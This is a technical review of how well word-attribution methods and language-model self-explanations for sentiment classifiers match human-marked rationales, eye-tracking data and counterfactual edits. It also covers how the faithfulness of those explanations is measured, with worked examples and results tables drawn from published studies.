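| "thin" | no | no | no | probably |
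| "but" | arguably | no | no | no |
| "acting" | arguably | no | no | probably |
| "not" | only with "bad" | no | yes, if deleted | no |
| "bad" | only with "not" | no, it suggests "negative" | yes, if replaced by "good" | perhaps |
| "not bad" | yes | yes | yes, if replaced by "awful" | perhaps |

Without "not", the sentence ends in "the acting is bad" and becomes negative, but nobody who saw only "not" could guess the sentiment. Readers probably look longer at "thin" than at "not", even though "thin" is evidence against the label.

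A person can also reverse the label by reordering the clauses, without changing any word. "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad" leans positive, but it leans negative when reordered as "The acting is not bad but the plot is thin." Highlighted words cannot show that the order of the clauses mattered.

Some attribution formulas are closer to one sense of "decisive" than another. Leave-one-out resembles the change sense, while running the classifier on only a few words tests whether those words are enough. Leave-one-out bars and the words people marked as support can therefore differ even when both are correct.

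### Words that support the label

Zaidan and colleagues' film-review rationales are the best-known data on support. They asked annotators to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case, but not to go out of their way to mark everything. Annotators could skim a plot summary even if they missed a phrase there, so they may never have considered some of the phrases they left unmarked. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, calculate that the marks cover 11.3% of the words in these reviews.

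Zaidan and colleagues also had four people, two of the paper's authors and two paid students, mark the same reviews. The least thorough marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. Of the least thorough annotator's phrases, 91.4% overlapped with a phrase someone else had marked, compared with 75.5% for the most thorough. Pairs of annotators agreed less. Only 39.7% of the most thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with one from the least thorough. The measure is lenient, since it counts two long phrases as a match if they share any text. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), a follow-up paper, treats an annotator's choice of phrases as partly random.

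The wording of the question matters too. Tan (2021) points out in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, whereas a later study of Yelp reviews asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. "Not bad" fits the second request because it reflects a mildly positive sentiment, but it would persuade few people to see a film.

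SST has no marked rationales, so Carton and colleagues derived them from its phrase ratings, using a simple algorithm to collect the strongly rated phrases in each sentence. These phrases cover 34.6% of the words, or about 6.5 words in a 19-word sentence. Carton and colleagues expect these rationales to be complete, because they include every strongly rated phrase, but don't expect this of the film-review marks. The higher percentage for SST therefore doesn't show that more of its words matter to readers.

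### Words that would be enough

Tan quotes some instructions for fact-checking data under which annotators judge whether the selected sentences alone would give them a strong reason to believe a claim. Sentiment annotators are not asked for this judgment directly, and SST's ratings of separate phrases only approximate it.

Another approach is to show marked words to someone else, as Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) did on a small scale in *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* Their main study used 250 SST sentences in English and in corrected Danish and Italian translations. Native speakers with linguistic training marked the text that supported the outcome, then ranked up to five single words by how meaningful they were. In "A warm, funny, engaging film", the annotator ranked "funny" first, "engaging" second and "warm" third.

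Two people annotated each language. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.73 for English, 0.71 for Danish and 0.64 for Italian, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Nine other people then guessed the sentiment of 28 examples. They were right 82% of the time with the marked words highlighted and 70% with plain text.

This suggests that readers can infer the label from the highlights, but not that the highlighted words would have decided it for an ordinary reader. One difficult sentence was "Turns a potentially forgettable formula into something strangely diverting". If an annotator has highlighted "strangely diverting" but not "forgettable", the choice of highlight reveals the label.

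Jørgensen and colleagues also compared the human marks with LIME and SHAP scores for multilingual classifiers. A token inside a marked span scored higher than a token outside it about 68.5% of the time with SHAP and 66.0% with LIME, where chance would give 50%. On the ranked words, however, LIME came slightly closer to the annotators than SHAP did.

### Words whose change would reverse the label

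In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to edit reviews instead of highlighting them. They took 2,500 IMDb reviews, leaving out the longest fifth of the collection, and gave each to two online workers. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read the results and rejected about 2%, mostly spam or reviews whose sentiment had not changed.

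Some edits replaced an opinion word, the kind of word a highlighter might mark. Others changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, or put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. One editor turned a world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic". That edit kept "fantastic" and inserted "supposed to be", so the original review has no word to highlight for the decisive change.

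Two editors of the same review often changed different parts of it. Of all the positions that either editor changed, both changed only 25.5% on average. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest reviews. Because there are many ways to reverse the sentiment of a long review, two editors may change different parts even if they agree about the review.

The edits also show how much a classifier's decisive words can differ from a person's. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 original reviews. It labelled 80.0% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51.0% of the rewritten ones, about the rate of guessing. BERT labelled 87.4% of the originals and 82.2% of the rewritten reviews correctly. The linear classifier had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism, though editors left such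 words alone when they reversed a review's sentiment. Rewriting exposes these shortcuts because the words stay in place while the label changes.

In another test, the researchers cut the edited passages out of the training reviews and trained classifiers on the remaining text. That text appears in both versions of a review, so a person could give it either label. A recurrent network trained this way still classified 60.2% of the original test reviews correctly, so the remaining words carry some information about the label. BERT classified 49.2% correctly, so it did not benefit from that information.

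### Words that hold the eyes

Eye-tracking equipment records where readers look and for how long, so they don't have to highlight words or say which ones mattered. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) uses two public collections of these recordings. For the first, ZuCo, 12 people read 400 sentences from SST. They had to rate the film for only 47 of these, as a check that they were paying attention, so most of the recordings have no rating from the reader. For the second, seven people labelled each of 392 sentences as they read.

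In ZuCo's recordings of people reading "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", "mesmerizing" took 33% of the total reading time, "achieves" took 23%, and "often" and "poetry" took 16% each. Many people would highlight "mesmerizing", but probably not "achieves". "Mesmerizing" is also the longest and perhaps the rarest word in the sentence, so readers might have looked at it longest even if they had no interest in the sentiment.

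Zhao and colleagues found that trained sentiment classifiers put more attention weight on adjectives, adverbs and sentiment words. They conclude that the classifiers focus on important words, as people do. This assumes that people look longest at the words that matter for the task.

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, give reasons to doubt it. They compared several predictors of reading time on ZuCo's film-review sentences. The best were E-Z Reader, a general model of eye movements that does not take sentiment into account, and word frequency, which predicts longer looks at rarer words. Both predicted gaze better than attention in BERT and similar models, even when the researchers traced the attention through all the layers. Fine-tuning BERT for sentiment did not bring its attention significantly closer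 to human gaze.

Brandl and colleagues also fed words to a fine-tuned BERT classifier one at a time. Starting with the words people looked at longest helped it reach the correct label about as much as starting with the words the E-Z Reader predicted they would look at longest. If readers' eyes had been drawn to evidence of sentiment, the order based on human gaze should have done better. Gaze seems to show mainly which words take time to read, so it is a poor substitute for asking people what decided the label.

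### Whose words count

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) tests whether different groups of people mark different words. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit annotators in six groups, which combined three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White) with two age bands (35 or younger, and 38 or older). They excluded people whose answers did not match their recruitment profile. Many of these had signed up as Latino but described themselves as White in the survey, which shows how rough the categories are. The analysis included 744 people, who annotated about ten items each.

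The items were 480 sentences from DynaSent (a collection of customer reviews), 263 sentences from SST, and 500 common-sense questions. The SST sentences came from ZuCo, so they now have both gaze recordings and human marks. One person from each group annotated each item.

Annotators first chose "positive", "negative" or "no sentiment". They then clicked on all the words they considered evidence for their choice. The instructions included examples of mixed reviews, such as one that praises the food but is negative overall because the service is so bad.

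Annotators are usually given the label, so letting them choose it was a deliberate change. Jørgensen and colleagues, for example, asked for text that supports "the outcome" and followed Zaidan and colleagues' guidelines, which have annotators justify a review's existing label. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues argue that people are bad at explaining other people's choices, and that a supplied label may suit the intuitions of some groups better than others. The results support their concern about labels. All the SST sentences already had a positive or negative label, but the six annotators agreed unanimously on only 152 of the 263, and on 209 of 480 for DynaSent.

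Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared the marked words only on items that every annotator had labeled the same way. White annotators' marks were the most similar to other people's on average, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on the sentiment tasks. Each sentence had only one annotator from each group, so the researchers could not check whether two members of the same group agree more than two people from different groups.

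The researchers then fine-tuned 16 models, including several versions of BERT, and scored the tokens with LRP and attention rollout. They marked the highest-scoring tokens, up to the average share of words that each group had marked. They measured agreement with token F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that the person had marked and the share of the person's words that were also among the model's.

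On both sentiment collections, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators on SST, where they matched the younger group better. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards older and White annotators, and suggest that the exception arises because SST's informal film reviews are popular with younger people.

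There may be a simpler explanation. Averaged over the 16 models, token F1 with LRP was only 0.29. A program that picks 30% of the words at random will also score about 0.3 against a person who marked 30%, and its score will rise if both mark more. The groups did not mark equal shares of the words:

| Annotators | DynaSent, younger | DynaSent, older | SST, younger | SST, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
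| Black | 32.5% | 33.7% | 25.1% | 32.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| White | 29.1% | 34.7% | 32.7% | 29.1% |

In all six comparisons, including the exception, the models better matched the age group that marked more words. The differences are also similar in size. The average gap in F1 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, and the shares in the table differ by up to 5.6 percentage points on DynaSent and 7.6 on SST. The apparent bias could therefore come largely from how much people marked rather than which words they chose. A comparison with random marks for each group would help to settle this.

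This problem affects two other findings less, because they compare models rather than groups. Larger models predicted labels better but did not match the words people marked any better, and with attention rollout they matched those words significantly worse on all three collections. A model that matched a group's labels well also did not necessarily match the words that group marked.

People also choose different words for the same label in other subjective tasks. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied hate speech in English and Portuguese. Agreement on the marked words was 0.49 in the English data and 0.62 in the Portuguese (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Researchers often keep only the words that a majority marked, which discards these differences. Muscato and colleagues recommend keeping a graded value for each word. If one annotator in three marks "but"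 in the sentence about the acting, the word scores a third in a graded rationale instead of the zero it would get from a majority vote.

### Reports or justifications

A person who marks a word might be reporting what led them to the label, or justifying a label they reached in some other way. Tan doubts that people can report their reasons reliably. Labelling a text may take less understanding than explaining the label, just as most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key but few can explain why. Tan also cites Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people's accounts of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. In research on admissions decisions, people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

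Sentiment seems a less likely subject for self-deception than race, and the evidence on the marks is mixed. Zaidan and colleagues timed annotators as they chose a label, marked words for a given label, or did both. For the same amount of text, each person took less time to do both together than to do the two tasks separately. The paper attributes this to people already finding reasons while choosing the label, so that marking only makes those reasons explicit. On this view, the marks are close to reports. But someone who does both tasks at once reads the review once instead of twice, which could account for the saved time.

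Other evidence better fits the view that people mark words to justify a verdict. In the task where annotators chose the label themselves, one person marked four passages as reasons for a positive verdict, and another marked parts of the same passages as reasons for a negative one. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' method of having annotators choose the label first ensures that they explain their own decision, but they still mark the words after making it, so they may still be justifying it.

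Even honest highlights would be an incomplete report. Tan classes highlights as evidence rather than explanation because they do not show how the words lead to the label. They can mark "not bad" without showing that "not" reverses "bad", or mark praise for the acting and a complaint about the plot without showing that the praise outweighs the complaint.

Evidence from rewritten reviews depends less on self-knowledge. An editor may be wrong about why the original seemed positive, but anyone can read the new version and check whether it is negative. The rewrite shows which changes are enough to reverse a reader's judgement, but not how the editor judged the original.

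### The case for using marked words anyway

Plausibility can be measured even when people do not know what led them to a label, because a justification for the label works as well as a report of its cause. If a person labels a review from a vague overall impression and then points to "the romance was enchanting", they would still offer that phrase to someone who asked why.

The marks also contain information about sentiment that a classifier can use. Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each training review, each with a marked phrase removed, and trained a linear classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copies. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Such a gain would be hard to explain if the annotator had marked phrases arbitrarily.

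Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten reviews give similar evidence. BERT labelled 89.4% of Yelp reviews correctly after training on a mixture of original and rewritten film reviews, compared with 85.3% after training on the same number of reviews that were all original. The mixture also raised its accuracy on Twitter posts from 79.3% to 82.9%. The changes people considered necessary to reverse a film review's sentiment evidently helped the classifier learn something about sentiment that also applies outside film reviews.

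The words people mark are not a complete list of the useful evidence. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on the marked phrases alone, it did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. Carton and colleagues found that a classifier's prediction sometimes changes when it is given only the marked words. So when annotators were free to skip evidence, a low score on a marked phrase is a clearer sign of disagreement than a high score on an unmarked one.

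## How closely attributions match the words people mark

In sentiment texts, the words with the highest attribution scores often match the words people mark better than random words would, but the margin ranges from large to none, depending on the classifier, the attribution method and the number of words selected. When language models are asked to name the decisive words, their answers can match people's choices much more closely than attribution scores computed from the same models do. These results mean little unless the match expected by chance is known.

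### Measuring overlap on ten words

Suppose a person marks "acting", "not" and "bad" in "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad". Suppose also an attribution gives "not" +0.9, "but" +0.7, "bad" +0.5, "plot" +0.3, "acting" +0.2, "thin" −1.6, and every "the" and "is" zero.

Some measures compare two sets of words, so the researcher first has to decide how many high-scoring words to keep. The top three are "not", "but" and "bad". Precision (P) is the share of the selected words that the person marked, and recall (R) is the share of the marked words that the method selected. Both are 2/3 here. Token F1 is their harmonic mean:

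F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.67

Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance. The method and the person agree on eight of the ten words, because both chose "not" and "bad" and neither chose six of the others. Two random choices of three words would agree on 58% of the words on average (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

Other measures use the whole ranking and need no cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The marked word scores higher in 18 of the 21 possible pairs here, so the AUC is 0.86. Random scores would average 0.5. Average precision is based on the share of marked words among all words down to and including each marked word in the ranking. These shares are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and their mean, 0.76, is the average precision. Random scores would average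 0.45 on this sentence, and little more than the share of words marked in long texts.

The cut-off makes a large difference to the first two measures, even though the scores and the marks stay the same:

| Words selected | Marked words among them | F1 | F1 for random words | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
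| 10 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |

Selecting the whole sentence takes no knowledge of sentiment and still gives an F1 of 0.46, so an F1 of 0.50 is impressive when selecting one word but poor when selecting eight.

Measures with the same name can also differ. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either set, which gives 2/4 for the top three words. Muscato and colleagues define IoU-F1 as 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), which always equals token F1 for a single text, so the example scores 0.67. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) instead counts a text as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5 and reports the share of texts that match, so the example scores 1.

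### Attention weights on Yelp reviews

The largest comparison of attention with the words people mark for sentiment used recurrent networks, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) had three online workers mark each of 5,000 Yelp reviews. The workers read the review, labelled it positive, negative or neither, and then highlighted the words that indicated that sentiment. The researchers chose this order after a pilot with eight people, in which agreement was 73% when participants read the whole review first and 69% when they could highlight as they read.

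The study trained networks on reviews of exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. Two networks used attention, one reading the text in both directions and the other only from beginning to end. A third network had one part that selected words and another that classified the review from those words alone. The table gives the AUC for each comparison.

| Comparison | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
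| One person with another | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Two-directional network with one person | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Two-directional network with words all three people marked | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| One-directional network with one person | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| Word-selecting network with one person | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 |

On short reviews, the two-directional network seems to match people almost as well as they match each other, but the AUC overstates how close it comes. Attention gives every word its own weight, while a person's marks only divide the words into two groups, which usually lowers the AUC between two people. In the ten-word example, keeping only the top three words and discarding their order lowers the AUC from 0.86 to 0.76. People marked 10 to 12 words in a 50-word review, so an AUC of 0.73 means that two people marked roughly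 six or seven of the same words.

The words that all three people marked, about five per short review, are probably the most obvious and so the easiest to match. The 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that the network agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

The two attention networks had similar accuracy on the short reviews, at 93% and 91%, but only the two-directional network's attention was a good match for the words people marked. Sen and colleagues suggest that this is because it has information from both sides of each word, as a reader does. Another explanation is that in a one-directional network, a high weight on a late word may reflect information carried over from earlier words.

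Sen and colleagues also used a dictionary of positive and negative words to check which kind each network highlighted. In negative reviews, people marked one positive word for every five negative ones, and the two-directional network's ratio was almost the same. The one-directional network highlighted more than twice as many positive words as negative ones, so its weights would often highlight praise in a review that it had correctly labelled negative.

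The word-selecting network is the most informative of the three about faithfulness, because its second part receives only the selected words and so must classify from them. On 200-word reviews, the selected words matched people's marks hardly better than chance, yet the network labelled 77% of the reviews correctly. Low overlap with people's marks therefore does not show that a selection misidentifies the words a classifier uses.

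### Gradients, LIME and other scores

Attention is only one source of word scores. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared nine ways of scoring words, including gradients, leave-one-out, LIME and sampled Shapley values. They applied these to BERT, to a recurrent network and to a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. The sentiment texts were tweets and the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had marked. They trained each network five times and also scored words with untrained copies that had random weights.

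The table shows average precision for one of the better methods, which multiplies the gradient by the input and takes the length of the resulting vector for each token.

| Network | Tweets, trained | Tweets, untrained | Film reviews, trained | Film reviews, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.774 | 0.499 | 0.193 | 0.079 |
| Convolutional | 0.774 | 0.501 | 0.113 | 0.093 |
| Recurrent | 0.697 | 0.544 | 0.110 | 0.107 |

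Random scores gave 0.573 on the tweets but 0.079 on the film reviews, because people had marked about half of each tweet and only 7% of each review. BERT's 0.193 on the reviews is therefore more than twice the chance level, although it is low compared with 0.774. It is still a weak match, since nobody marked most of the high-scoring words in a long review.

The untrained copies serve as a control. If an untrained network's attributions match the words people mark as well as a trained network's do, the match does not come from what the network learned. On film reviews, which the recurrent network classified badly, its untrained copy matched people almost as well as its trained one. BERT's match disappeared without training.

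How the software combines the scores for each embedding entry mattered as much as the choice of method. When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the entries instead of taking the vector's length, BERT's average precision on tweets fell from 0.774 to 0.620. They suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. The length matches the words people mark more closely, but unlike the average, it has no sign to show whether a word counted for or against the label.

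More accurate classifiers do not reliably produce attributions that match people's marks better. Wang and colleagues, at Baidu, collected marks for 1,500 SST sentences and 400 longer film reviews. They asked annotators to mark sets of words, each set just enough to support the label. The marks covered 20% of the text on average, and the researchers selected the same share of each text, taking the words with the highest attribution scores. With integrated gradients, a recurrent network and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, had token F1 scores of 0.369 and 0.374, despite accuracies of 78% and 94%. Across all the models, F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.37 for integrated gradients, from 0.37 to 0.42 for LIME and from 0.23 to 0.37 for attention. Random selection would score about 0.2. A larger version of RoBERTa had the highest accuracy, 95%, but its attention had the lowest F1.

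Some sentences give attributions no clear target to match. For *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) had more than one data scientist mark words in each of 1,973 film-review sentences. In 934 of these, no word was marked by all of the sentence's annotators. These include 82 that nobody could explain by marking words, such as "not even the hanson brothers can save it", where the reader has to know who the Hansons are.

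El Zini and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and anchors on eight classifiers. Anchors looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change. Its words were the closest match to those people marked, but when the researchers gave the classifiers only the selected words, LIME's words led to the correct label most often for all eight classifiers.

The weakest match is in *SAINT* (Yimam, Belay and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 6,400 social-media posts and comments in Amharic, English, German and Hausa. One trained annotator per language marked positive and negative passages. The researchers fine-tuned six BERT-like models and scored the words with integrated gradients. F1 between the attributions and the marked passages ranged from 0.06 to 0.24, and was at most 0.13 in English.

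The scoring rule may explain much of this. Yimam and colleagues labelled a word "positive" if its score was above zero and "negative" if it was below, however small the score. This left almost no words neutral, although annotators leave most words unmarked. If an annotator marked 15% of the words in a text, labelling every word "positive" or "negative" by coin toss would give an F1 of about 0.13. The results may be close to chance, but the match might have been better than chance under a rule that kept only the largest scores.

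Predicting the marked words was also hard. Even when the researchers trained the same kinds of models directly on the annotators' marks, the best F1 in English was 0.16. A model that predicts the marks poorly after training on them is unlikely to produce attributions that match them.

### Words that language models name

Language models can explain their own classifications, and researchers can also apply attribution methods to them, so both kinds of explanation can be compared with the same human marks. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, made this comparison for Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral. They used the 263 SST sentences for which Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had collected marks and the 250 from Jørgensen and colleagues, including the Danish and Italian translations. For the first set, they kept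 only the marks of people who had chosen the correct label, then selected the words that at least about half of those people had marked.

The model first labelled the sentence. If the label was correct, the researchers asked the model for individual words that supported it. Without a limit, models returned about 80% of the words, while people had marked about 30%, so the researchers capped the number of words at the number people had marked in that sentence. They also scored the tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starting from the model's output for the correct label, and kept the same number of highest-scoring tokens.

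On the English sentences, agreement (κ) between the models' self-explanations and the words people marked was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), agreement with people was near zero, except that the two Llama models showed slight agreement on one set. The LRP scores also barely agreed with the self-explanations. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that LRP was close to chance on smaller models too, so its low agreement with people is not limited to large models.

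Mixtral's κ of 0.35 is lower partly because Mixtral named only 14% to 15% of the words, about half as many as people marked. Even if people had marked every word it named, κ would have been only about 0.55, so 0.35 reflects a closer match than it seems to.

For the other three models, F1 with the human marks exceeded the 0.5 to 0.6 that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues reported between groups of people. But the target was easier, as with the Yelp reviews, because a majority choice leaves out individuals' more unusual marks. SST was probably also in the models' training data, and Brandl and Eberle say they can't rule out that the marks were too. Memorisation of English sentences is a less likely explanation because the models did well in Danish and Italian, where κ for Llama 3.1 was 0.54 to 0.59, but the translations and their marks were also public.

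The models were given much the same task as the annotators, which was to find words that support a given label. A high κ therefore shows that a model can do the annotators' task, but not that the words it picks are the ones that led to its own label. The same applies to the prompted models in Yimam and colleagues' study, which were told to act as annotation experts and tag words that expressed the overall sentiment. Their F1 reached 0.44 in Amharic and 0.35 in English, well above the figures for integrated gradients.

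Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* that attributions usually match people better than self-explanations do, which seems to contradict this pattern. But none of their three tasks was sentiment, and the result depends on how well the models could do the task. On short biographies, where Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 identified the person's medical occupation 83% to 90% of the time, self-explanations matched people better for all three models. Their F1 was 0.44, 0.50 and 0.60, against 0.41, 0.38 and 0.46 for the best attribution method.

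Attributions did best on a task where the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Before fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on this task was only 31% to 38% with three possible labels. Fine-tuning on the labels raised the F1 of gradient times input for every model but lowered the F1 of self-explanations, from 0.43 to 0.30 for Llama 3. Sentiment classification is more like the biography task, because current language models do it well without extra training.

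Some researchers now also use language models to produce the reference words. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a model wrote the rationales for SST and two people independently checked 195 of them. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's α, which has the same scale as κ. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports the same figures and uses 50 SST examples to evaluate a version of LIME. But people who check proposed rationales may agree more readily than people who start from an unmarked text. A method that matches such rationales may also be matching the words a language model tends to select rather than the words people would mark.

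### Removing the words

Brandl and Eberle also separately masked the words that people marked, those that models named and those that LRP selected, and measured the probability of the correct answer. The effects were broadly similar, and the source with the largest effect varied by model and task. So a self-explanation could match people's choices far better than LRP did without being clearly better or worse at finding words the model depended on.

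The paper suggests self-explanations as a more accessible alternative to attributions. Similar effects from removing the two sets of words don't show that the two are equally faithful. Sets with few words in common can have similar effects because the sentence contains redundant evidence, or because neither set matters much. Brandl and Eberle describe the effect of removing the LRP words as limited, and found that the most relevant tokens were usually in the instructions, which stayed in place.

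Fayyaz and colleagues ran a similar test but counted how often masking changed the label. On the biographies, before fine-tuning, the results were:

| Words masked | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| Named by the model | 19% | 21% | 37% |
| Gradient times input | 28% | 37% | 29% |
| Marked by people | 44% | 50% | 41% |

On this task, the words that people considered decisive had the largest effect on the label for all three models, although people had no access to the models. After fine-tuning, words from the best attribution method changed the label more often than words from self-explanations for every model and task.

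The test can also fail completely when a model is heavily biased towards particular labels. On the sentence-pair task, this bias meant that masking the entire input never changed the label that Mistral or Llama 2 gave before fine-tuning, so the test could not have shown any words to be important.

### Why the words differ

Some mismatches come from the comparison itself. One cause is selecting a fixed share of the words, such as the 20% that Wang and colleagues used. In a 20-word sentence, that is four words, so the highest possible F1 is 0.40 if a person marked only one word and 0.67 if the person marked eight. Selecting as many words as the person marked avoids this but gives the method information it would not normally have. When Fayyaz and colleagues told Llama 3 how many words people had marked in each biography, its F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.60.

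Function words such as "the" and "was" can lower agreement scores when people mark whole phrases. If someone marks "the romance was enchanting" and a method selects only "romance" and "enchanting", F1 is 0.67, even though the two hardly disagree. Jørgensen and colleagues asked annotators to mark connected phrases. Brandl and Eberle found that words like "and" and "but" were more common in those marks than in the models' selections, and they attribute this to the annotators' instructions.

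Attributions can also highlight tokens that people would never mark, such as punctuation and BERT's special markers. A hyphen was among the eight tokens that LRP selected most often for Mistral on SST. For Llama 3.1 in Danish, the list included fragments and garbled forms of common words such as "på" ("on"). With a prompted model, the instructions add many more tokens, which can receive most of the relevance. Leaving them out of the ranking makes the comparison with people fairer, but it also hides the finding that the model's answer depended heavily on the wording of the request.

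Attributions can also differ from the words people mark when the classifier predicts the wrong label. People usually justify the correct label, so a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should point to different words. Yimam and colleagues give this as one reason for their low scores, because some of their classifiers did little better than 50% on overall sentiment. Brandl and Eberle avoided the problem by using only correct predictions.

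Topic words are harder to interpret. For Llama 2 on SST, the tokens that LRP selected most often included "movie", "comedy" and "film", while people's most frequent choices were mainly words like "funny", "beautifully" and "bad". The topic words could be noise from the attribution method or real shortcuts, like "romantic" and "horror" in the linear classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained. Removing all topic words from the ranking would improve the match with people, but might also remove the evidence a developer needs to find a shortcut.

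## What makes an attribution faithful, and how this is tested

Researchers usually test whether an attribution is faithful by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. If "dull" has the highest score in a negative review, masking "dull" should change the prediction more than masking most other words. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether "dull" is a good reason for the prediction. But the results depend heavily on how researchers mask the words, how many they mask and which classifier they test. On sentiment texts, several popular methods barely beat random scores in some of these tests.

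### A definition that allows for degrees

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. This definition is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to write down a reasoning process or to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers get around this by relying on assumptions, often unstated, about what reasoning is like.

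Some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. This is close to implementation invariance, and both are open to doubt because two networks can reach identical outputs by different steps. Other tests assume that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so its attributions for two nearly identical reviews should be similar. Tests that remove words assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse this last assumption, and it fails for "not bad", where "not" changes the effect of "bad".

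Jacovi and Goldberg reject human approval as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject tests that rely on the correct labels, because wrong predictions, such as the positive label for the science-fiction review, should be explained as faithfully as right ones.

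Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for plain sentences but not for ones with negation. They leave it to future work to decide how faithful a method must be for a given use.

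### Keeping the selected words, and removing them

Two measures, popularised by the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, give faithfulness a number. Both need a set of selected words, r, such as the highest-scoring fifth of a review. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label on the full text x. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = 1 − [p(x) − p(r alone)]

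Carton and colleagues use this version, in which a high value is good on both measures. They also replace negative differences with zero, which keeps both measures between 0 and 1. DeYoung and colleagues leave sufficiency as the difference itself, so in their results a low sufficiency value is good.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.92 probability of being positive. A person has marked some words in it, and an attribution method has selected the same number of words.

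| Selected words | Probability with only these words | Probability without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the person | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Highest attribution scores | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Even if they look odd, the attribution's words explain this prediction better than the person's do. The person may still be right about why the review is positive, but this classifier mostly used something else.

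Each measure misses some problems that the other partly detects. In the earlier review where either "wonderful" or "superb" was enough, selecting only "wonderful" gives a sufficiency of 0.96 but a comprehensiveness of 0.04. The attributions being compared must also select the same number of words, because selecting the whole text gives perfect sufficiency.

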